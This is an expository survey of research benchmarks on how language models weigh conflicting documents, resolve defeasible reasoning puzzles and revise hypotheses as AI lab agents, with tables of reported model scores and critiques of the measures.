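Outside such problems, a model has to judge reliability from a description. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers contradict each other. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, separately, which of the two reported states the model would choose. They then swapped the records and measured how much the choices changed:

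| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

If nothing else distinguishes the reports, Bayes' rule favours the observer with the better record, so a model that applied it would switch every time. But the researchers don't mark either choice as wrong, and a model may have relied on some other detail of the scenario. The result still rules out the simplest explanation for the weak responses, that the models failed to identify the more reliable observer.

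Changing the prompt made some models rely more on the records. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts increased the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26, and organising those facts in a list with a principle for weighing evidence increased it to 64. The model could use this information but mostly didn't unless prompted, so a single score would be a poor measure of its ability.

The same study separated the effect of repetition from that of new evidence. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass it on changed them by 6. Giving the second speaker evidence of their own changed them by a further 59 points, so the model was evidently not just counting reports.

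Older open models were easier to sway. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 of them contradictory tables about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't use stored knowledge to choose between them. Most models favoured information from government agencies and newspapers over information from individuals and social media users. But repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse that preference, even though the repetition added no evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, where documents paraphrasing one argument could outweigh documents with distinct support.

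### How testers create the disagreement

The oldest of the common methods is to swap one name for another. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of it in the accompanying passage. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". The researchers considered only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

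memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A ratio of zero means that whenever the model gave one of the two answers, it gave the one in the passage. Larger models had higher ratios. One model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Automatically swapping answers damages some items. In a sample the researchers checked, the substituted answer matched the one a human reader would pick in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original passages. Some swaps also produce absurd claims, such as a war with Taiwan in 1917, which a reader who knows some history has good reason to reject.

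In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how absurd the false answers were. They altered the answers to 1,294 questions, multiplying numbers by 0.1 to 10 and changing a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. One question was about the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

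When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus, the best of the six models, did so 31% of the time. Models were less likely to follow a document the further its answer was from the truth, and more likely when they were unsure of their own answer. Both tendencies are consistent with Bayes' rule, but they don't protect users from a plausible mistake like 45 mg, which a solver can reject only if its own knowledge is good.

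*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on real disagreements. GPT-4 wrote controversial yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The researchers turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept a page only if two language models agreed on which side it took. In the resulting benchmark, ConflictingQA, models read one page from each side and chose an answer.

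Models chose a page's answer more often if the page was closely related to the question. Just adding a sentence at the top stating that the text was about that question helped. Scientific references and a neutral tone made no difference or slightly reduced how often models chose the page's answer. The researchers contrast this with the way people judge credibility, but a model that can't check a reference may be right to ignore it. Responding to the added sentence is harder to defend, because it contains no evidence.

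These models are now several generations old. Newer benchmarks use language models to write the falsehoods and check the items. For *Where's Waldo?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra inserted a false version of a fact into a document, and GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed that the document supported the false answer. The benchmark keeps only questions about facts newer than the tested model's training data, and only if the model answers them incorrectly without a document. On average, 23.8% of the questions remain.

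### When to follow the document

The 2021 study counted ignoring the document as a failure, whereas in ClashEval the more common failure was following it. Models changed in the three years between the studies, but the marking also differed. Longpre and colleagues treat the altered passage as correct because they want to know whether a model reads what it is given, while Wu and colleagues treat the truth as correct. A model that repeats the altered answer "Taiwan" to a question about 1917 would therefore be marked right in the 2021 study but wrong in ClashEval.

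Even when everyone agrees that the truth is what counts, the best policy depends on how often the documents are right. Take the scoring rule for guessing and declining, with a penalty of one point for a wrong answer. If a share π of documents is right, always following them earns on average

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a model that ignores the documents and is right 60% of the time from memory averages 0.2. Always following the documents is better only if more than 60% of them are right. Doing so would average −0.78 in a 2026 rerun of ClashEval, where 11% of the documents were unaltered, but 0.9 in a library where 95% of documents are right.

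Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Don't Pick a Winner*. The average score of any fixed rule is a straight line in π, the share of reliable documents, while the best achievable score is a convex curve that never falls below any of these lines. A rule that is best at one value of π can therefore be beaten at another. In an experiment that supports this, they asked the same questions with correct, missing, false or contradictory facts in the prompt, and none of the 13 existing methods they tried did well with both correct and false facts.

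The experiment also updates the findings from 2024. On questions Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer correctly from memory, it gave the right answer only 8% of the time after reading false facts. This rose to 67% when it first wrote notes from memory about those facts, so the knowledge was available in the model but had gone unused. The effect is larger than the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o, though the tests differ and neither Qwen nor the smaller Llama model in the study is among today's strongest.

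In the rerun of ClashEval, one of the best results for Llama came from a method that ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions. On unaltered documents, that method scored 54 points lower on a 100-point scale than Pham Van and Tran's system. Nobody had told the model that nine in ten documents were false, so a low score on ClashEval partly reflects a level of trust in documents that would be sensible elsewhere. Pham Van and Tran's system lets the user set π, but it estimated its own accuracy poorly on the new material and didn't help when the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

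*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gives models a wrong answer and describes its source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The Gemma model adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the figure was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%, while GPT-5.4's behaviour changed little. To judge either response, you would also need to know how confident the model was in its own answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, its answer is more likely to be correct than one the model is 80% sure of, but a model that is 95% sure should keep its own answer.

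When a question is hypothetical, the model should follow the prompt's premise even if it contradicts stored knowledge. "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" also requires two hops, because the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris and then take the country from the prompt. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this ability with yes/no questions about causes in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise matched their stored knowledge, but close to the 50% chance level when it contradicted that knowledge.

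Some of these failures may be misunderstandings. In one example, the model is told that excessive rain makes deserts expand and asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model might treat the statement as a mistake to ignore rather than a premise to accept. An explicit "if", as in the Paris question, makes it clear that the statement is a premise.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

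Most of these tests ask for a single answer. People also ask models for reports that draw on many documents, and a report can describe some disagreements correctly and omit others. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to measure this. A language model splits the response into simple claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

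There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

count score = contested claims / all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

Suppose a response states that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and that it has a café. The website supports the first claim, three guidebooks contradict it, and no source contradicts the second. The count score is 1/2, and the ratio score is the average of 3/4 and 0, or 0.375. If the response instead reports, in a single claim, that the website lists the museum as closed on Tuesdays but the guidebooks list it as open, every document supports part of the claim. The method counts partial support as support, so both scores are zero.

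To check the labelling, the researchers assembled ConflictBench from 2,293 examples in existing datasets, including ConflictingQA. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were correct (an F1 of 0.94). GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well.

The true figure may be higher. The researchers inspected 50 of the roughly 150 errors and found that 28 came from faulty reference labels. For example, one passage about possible Olympic sports was labeled "supports" for a claim about surfing, though it didn't mention surfing. Another 11 passages contradicted themselves, six errors were mistakes of inference, and five involved confusion between people or things. If the sample is representative, more than half of the measured errors came from the labels rather than the method. But the researchers looked only at cases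 where the method and the label disagreed. When both were wrong in the same way, the benchmark counted the answer as correct. Such shared errors are a real possibility in ConflictingQA, since language models produced its labels too.

Detecting conflicts turned out to be much easier than writing about them well. The researchers gave three models the contradictory pages for 100 ConflictingQA questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. Some prompts also told the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, either briefly or with detailed rules. These were the shares of contested claims:

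| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims remained contested whatever instructions the models were given. The researchers conclude that models often take one side despite contradictory evidence, but they point out a weakness in the measure. A careful report might state that one study found a risk and another didn't. If the software splits this into two claims, each may count as contested, even though the report is balanced. Detailed attribution rules encourage such sentences, which may be why the rules didn't lower the share of contested claims.

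The ratio scores also make the result look less alarming. GPT-5.4 mini with no instruction had a ratio score of 0.146. If contested claims account for all of that score, then on average about 28% of the documents that took a side on a contested claim opposed it, so many contested claims had majority support among those documents.

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, even though a majority of documents can be wrong. In 2024 a search engine advised people to eat one rock a day, based on a satirical article. If that article were among the documents, ConflictScore would count a plain statement that people shouldn't eat rocks as contested.

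The method was more useful as feedback. The researchers gave models web pages to help them answer questions about common misconceptions, then showed them the conflicts the method had found and let them answer again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to pay attention to the evidence. On questions where the method found a conflict, the model corrected 74% of its wrong answers and made only 3% of its right ones wrong. In one case, a model first answered correctly about chewing gum in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are illegal according to the answer key, but changed its answer because several pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

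### Weighing evidence or just hedging

A response can get a perfect ConflictScore by describing every point as disputed. Such an answer would suit a question about unlimited holiday but not one about eating rocks. To tell whether a model weighs evidence or just hedges, testers have to change the evidence and see whether the hedging changes too.

Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting tables and an option to abstain. When two tables are equally plausible and nothing is known about their sources, "can't be answered" is the right response. If one table comes from a government agency and the other from an anonymous user, a model has some reason to choose. Qwen2.5-32B sensibly gave abstaining a lower average probability with sources (46%) than without them (59%), but for Qwen2.5-14B the probability rose from 46% to 56% when sources were included. The smallest Qwen model and all three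 OLMo models almost never abstained in either case. Information about sources barely affected most of these models' tendency to commit or hedge.

Questions without any conflict are a useful control because a model that hedges by default will fail them. Cattan and colleagues include 161 such questions, for which the expected response is a direct answer with no mention of alternatives. They also found that models responded more appropriately when told to consider what kind of conflict the documents contained. A general instruction to be cautious had done little to improve the reports on controversial subjects, though the tasks and measures were different.

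The museum item could separate the two habits more precisely if testers asked for a probability as well as an answer. If the website and one guidebook both list the museum as closed, the probability that it is closed should be about 95%. That should fall to 79% if the guidebook disagrees and to 41% if three independent guidebooks disagree, but it should be 79% again if two of those three are copies of the third. A model that hedges out of habit would advise the visitor to phone ahead in the last three cases and give much the same probability each time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could probably pass this version, since they did almost perfectly when the prompt supplied all the figures. In a harder version, the model would have to infer that the guidebooks are copies, perhaps because all three misspell the founder's name in the same way.

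## Withdrawing a conclusion when new evidence defeats it

If a museum's website lists it as closed on Tuesdays, someone with no other information will reasonably conclude that it is. They should change their mind if a friend then sends a photo taken inside the museum this Tuesday. The first inference was sensible but defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it.

New information can't overturn a deduction in this way. If a conclusion c follows deductively from a set of facts F, it also follows from F together with any other facts G:

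if F ⊨ c, then F ∪ G ⊨ c

If all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is a bird, and no additional fact about Tweety will change that conclusion. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, contrast this with rules of thumb. "Birds fly" implies that Tweety flies, but "penguins do not fly" implies that it doesn't, so a solver also has to know that the rule about penguins takes priority.

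### Losing a conclusion or losing the reason for it

The photo is evidence that the museum is open. Suppose the visitor instead learns that nobody has ever checked the opening hours on the website. This removes the reason for thinking the museum is closed, but it isn't evidence that the museum is open. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) use the standard terms for such cases. The first is a rebutting attack, which targets a conclusion, and the second is an undercutting attack, which targets the step from the evidence to the conclusion. An undermining attack targets a premise, as when the visitor discovers that the website belongs to a different museum.

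The two kinds of evidence should affect a probability differently. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the website alone makes it 90% likely that the museum is closed, and a contrary guidebook lowers this to 79%. Learning instead that the website's hours are worthless returns the probability to its original 50%, but can't lower it any further. A test that offers only "open" and "closed" as answers can't show whether a model understands this, so a good test must also allow "unknown".

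### A chain of witnesses

Witness puzzles make a solver withdraw and restore a conclusion several times. In one written by Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Alice reports that the train is late and Bob reports that Alice is lying. The solver should believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. More witnesses can join the chain, each accusing the one before:

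| Latest witness | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dan | Believe that the train is late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | stands | | | | yes |
| Bob accuses Alice | falls | stands | | | no |
| Charlie accuses Bob | stands | falls | stands | | yes |
| Dan accuses Charlie | falls | stands | falls | stands | no |

Charlie never mentions Alice or the train, but his statement restores Alice's by defeating Bob's. A solver has to resolve each conflict and use the result to resolve the next, so the puzzle tests chaining and conflict together. "No" means only that Alice's report gives no reason to believe that the train is late, though it may still be late.

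In a single chain, the answer is "yes" whenever the number of witnesses is odd, so a solver can count them. This shortcut fails on branching puzzles. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, there are three witnesses but the answer is "no". If Dan then accuses Charlie, the answer is still "no" because Bob's accusation stands.

A program represents each puzzle as an attack graph, in which every statement is a point and every accusation is an arrow. It can make the graph longer or add branches, then fill in names and statements from lists. Steging and colleagues generated 2,500 chains of up to 25 witnesses and 2,540 branching puzzles of up to 15. They tested seven models from 2024, six of which took the full sets:

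| Accuracy | Chains | Branching puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 75% |
| Always answering "no" | 48% | 91% |

The last row is a shortcut baseline, which beats every model on branching puzzles. Because so many answers in the set are "no", accuracy mostly measures how often a model says "yes".

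Most of the models tended to accept the first witness's statement. GPT-4o solved nearly all the chains with two witnesses but did badly on longer chains with an even number of witnesses. GPT-4o-mini failed even with two. Its answer cited a lack of additional evidence for Bob's accusation, although it accepted Alice's report without any. On the branching puzzle with Bob, Charlie and Dan, GPT-4o followed the accusations from Alice through Charlie to Dan and left out Bob. It solved the same puzzle when the statements came in reverse order.

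The rule could also be read to mean that any accusation counts as "testimony that they are lying", in which case Alice loses her credibility as soon as Bob speaks and never gets it back. Under that reading, "no" would be a correct answer on a chain of three, but the more common mistake, answering "yes" on chains of four or more, would still be wrong.

The seventh model, o1-preview, was an early reasoning model. It solved all 75 of the chains it attempted, sometimes by identifying the pattern of odd and even numbers. On 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, it scored 91.6%. All 22 of its errors came from accepting the first witness's testimony when it shouldn't have. The published figures imply that the answer was "yes" in only 12 of these puzzles. A model that always answered "no" would therefore have scored 95%, but it would have missed those 12, all of which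 o1-preview got right.

### Ranked rules

BoardgameQA uses ranked rules instead of accusations, and the model has to label a statement as proved, disproved or unknown. In one item, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Under one rule, the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. Under a higher-ranked rule, anyone who attacks the cat's fields doesn't build there. The frog has more money than the other two combined, and nothing in the item establishes that it attacks the fields, so the higher-ranked rule doesn't apply and the frog builds.

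A conflict between two rules is harder to resolve when the rule the solver is using ranks lower than its rival, because the solver also has to check that the rival's conditions can't be met. If the rule ranks higher, the solver can ignore the rival. In 2023, models did slightly better when most conflicts were of the easier kind. In a further comparison, all four models got worse as the number of conflicts increased. They also often gave the right answer with a wrong proof, so their scores overstated how well they reasoned.

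*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, includes a version that needs longer chains of inference. On its 200 questions, GPT-4o scored 41%, o3-mini 53% and DeepSeek-R1 75.5%, where guessing would score 33%. Both models that beat GPT-4o by a clear margin were reasoning models. The difference between the two is too large to be luck, but the scores don't explain it.

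ArgGYM tests newer models on a wider range of tasks. A model may have to work out which claims stand, predict what an update will change, or add an argument that defeats a particular claim. A program computes the consequences of each answer, so it can accept any argument that works. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45% of the 1,440 tasks, including 57.5% of the simplest third and 35% of the most complex third. Thinking raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 14.4% to 27.3%.

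These scores look low for 2026, but an answer earns credit only if every part is right, and the formal system ranks arguments by technical rules that few people would know. Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on newly generated problems of the same type. Its success rate on problems it hadn't seen rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, and it improved even on configurations absent from its training. Unfamiliarity with the system therefore probably explains a good part of the low scores. The improvement carried over to only some other benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence that the model got better at defeasible reasoning in general.

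### Detective stories

A murder mystery has no numbered rules, and it combines three demands that other tests make separately. The reader has to link facts, judge what they make probable, and choose between suspects who both look guilty. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) generated 250 such stories for *MuSR*, most of them about 900 words long and each with two suspects. The murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has only two of these and a suspicious but irrelevant trait, such as belonging to a gang. Both suspects therefore have three incriminating features, so a solver can't identify the murderer by counting them.

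The stories never state these features directly. GPT-4 broke each one into smaller facts. For example, it might replace an opportunity with the fact that the suspect had a key to the victim's study, and then replace that with an explanation of how the suspect got the key. A filter rejected facts that gave the inference away, for example by using the word "motive". GPT-4 then wrote the story in chapters, because it left out many of the facts when it wrote everything at once. Choosing the suspect with the longer chapter gives the right answer half the time, the same as guessing.

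GPT-4 named the right suspect in 64.8% of the mysteries it had helped to write when given only the story and the question. A majority vote of three human readers was right in 94.1% of the cases they tried. But the human readers had been told that the murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. With the same instructions, GPT-4 scored 80.4%, and with a worked example as well, 86%. Much of the original gap therefore came from GPT-4 not knowing the rule that defined the right answer. That rule is stricter than real detective work, where a strong motive and a weak alibi might outweigh a missing weapon.

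GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the stories have been public since 2023, so a current model's score would be more informative on newly generated stories. A model that has the whole mystery in its prompt can weigh everything at the end without ever having concluded that the wrong suspect was guilty, whereas a reader may change their mind halfway through.

### One fact at a time

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents the evidence over several turns of a conversation and asks for a conclusion after each, so that the model commits to an answer before it sees all the evidence. In an invented example, the model is first told that zimbers usually glow and that Pim is a zimber, and is asked whether Pim glows. The second turn adds that wet zimbers don't glow, and the third adds that Pim is wet. The made-up words stop the model from answering from stored knowledge.

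Nearly all nine models handled supporting evidence better than evidence that defeated their current belief. GPT-5.1 answered 64.3% of the questions about default rules correctly in the easier conversations and 55.1% in the harder ones. It did much better on questions about properties inherited through a family of categories, answering 93% correctly for the easier single-line families.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the pattern as confirmation bias, and measure it with

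bias gap = accuracy on supporting updates − accuracy on defeating updates

When an update supports the current answer, repeating that answer is correct, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100% on supporting updates and 0% on defeating ones. A large gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show whether a model is biased against contrary evidence or fails to notice that anything important has changed.

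Several models correctly identified that an update weakened the conclusion but kept it anyway, which is evidence that inattention isn't the only cause. This may be less inconsistent than it sounds, because evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, as the contrary guidebook did. In these conversations, however, the rules determine the answer exactly, so working out their consequences is enough to determine when to withdraw the conclusion.

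### Agents in the laboratory

In April 2026, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, including N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka, published *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which examined whether AI agents revise their beliefs while doing scientific work. The tasks covered eight fields and included identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and reconstructing a hidden circuit from measurements. Some only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation.

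The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple agent designs. In one, called ReAct, the model writes down its thoughts along with each action, and in the other it only calls tools. The choice of model affected success far more than the choice of design.

They then analysed a sample of the ReAct records. Science News puts the sample at 619 tasks, while an appendix of the paper gives 626. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence or judgements and drew links between them. A program searched the resulting diagrams for particular patterns:

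| Share of records in which the agent | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| never tested one of its hypotheses | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The figures for individual models come from an appendix table. The text beside it gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table fits the overall result better.

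Some of the failures are clear. In one record, Claude thought that a compound was an isopropyl ester, simulated its spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. Doubting the simulation is an undercutting argument that is sometimes good, but it fails here because the number of hydrogen atoms follows directly from the proposed structure, however rough the rest of the simulation is. In another record, Claude obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then ignored the list and guessed structures one by one.

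The researchers also tested whether agents could recover from a bad start. They replayed nearly all of a failed attempt and let the agent finish it. In the tasks on ions and molecular structures, agents then succeeded at most 12% of the time, although they otherwise solved these tasks in 20–80% of attempts. The earlier mistakes seem to have held them back, much as wrong running totals led models to make further addition errors. But the ion task provides a limited amount of solution, so the replayed steps may also have used up what the agent needed for further tests.

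### What the percentages count

One unused result is enough to count a whole record toward the 68%, so the figure can be high even when agents use most of their evidence. If an agent receives 20 results per record and has a 5.5% chance of not using each one, independently of the others, about 68% of its records will contain at least one unused result. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files. This way of counting probably explains why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), although agents did best on the routine ones. It may also explain why Claude, which performed best and tended to call the most tools, left evidence unused more often than the others.

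The annotation may have exaggerated the problem further. Claude read each record in overlapping sections of 20 messages, with instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a result 30 messages later, Claude could miss the connection, and the result would count as unused. In a sample of 25 records, human experts agreed with 95.7% of the annotations, but they seem to have rated the labels and links Claude produced, which is a weaker check on the ones it left out.

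The paper's 53% figure is for hypotheses that the agent never tested, though Science News describes it as claims made without any supporting evidence. In one example, an agent inferred parts of a molecule from peaks in its spectrum, then moved on to another measurement. The record counts towards the 53% because the agent never tested the inference, even though it had evidence for it.

An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% doesn't mean that agents ignored contrary evidence in the other 74% of records. A fairer comparison is with the records in which an agent left a contradiction unresolved, which made up 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS. Claude revised a hypothesis in 41% of its records, more than the 23% in which it left a contradiction unresolved, though a single record can contain both.

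### Why updating can look exact in one test and poor in another

In ProteinWorld, the game of invented proteins, some models' probability updates were almost exactly correct. Strict annotation can explain part of the difference between these results and those of the laboratory agents, but it can't explain the isopropyl ester case.

Written reasoning is one likely cause. The near-exact results came from models with thinking turned on, and thinking also helped in the witness puzzles and ArgGYM. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, took the laboratory test, although Science News reported that agents built on such models had yet to do so. It revised its hypotheses least often, but it also produced badly formatted output in 41% of its records, which makes it a poor representative of reasoning models. Results for the strongest reasoning models of 2026 are still missing.

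The prompts differ too. ProteinWorld gives the model every hypothesis and requires a new probability for each after the experiments. A laboratory agent has to generate the hypotheses itself and identify, without a reminder, when a result bears on one. GPT-4's improvement on the murder mysteries when given guidance on what to look for suggests that this difference matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Sadhu and colleagues asked for a conclusion after every new fact and models still kept the old one.

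The length of the work may also contribute, since agents had 20 to 40 calls to the model and could lose track of an early result. Within each field, however, widening the scope of a task didn't change how often agents tested or revised their ideas. That makes length a less convincing explanation than the other two, although wider tasks aren't always longer.

ProteinWorld also doesn't test the decision that Claude got wrong with the ester. Its prompt specifies how noisy each experiment is, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a surprising result reflects the protein or a fault in the equipment. In a laboratory, a contaminated sample or a bug in a program can produce a result that contradicts a true hypothesis. A chemist who abandoned a hypothesis after every odd reading would revise far more often than these agents did, often mistakenly.
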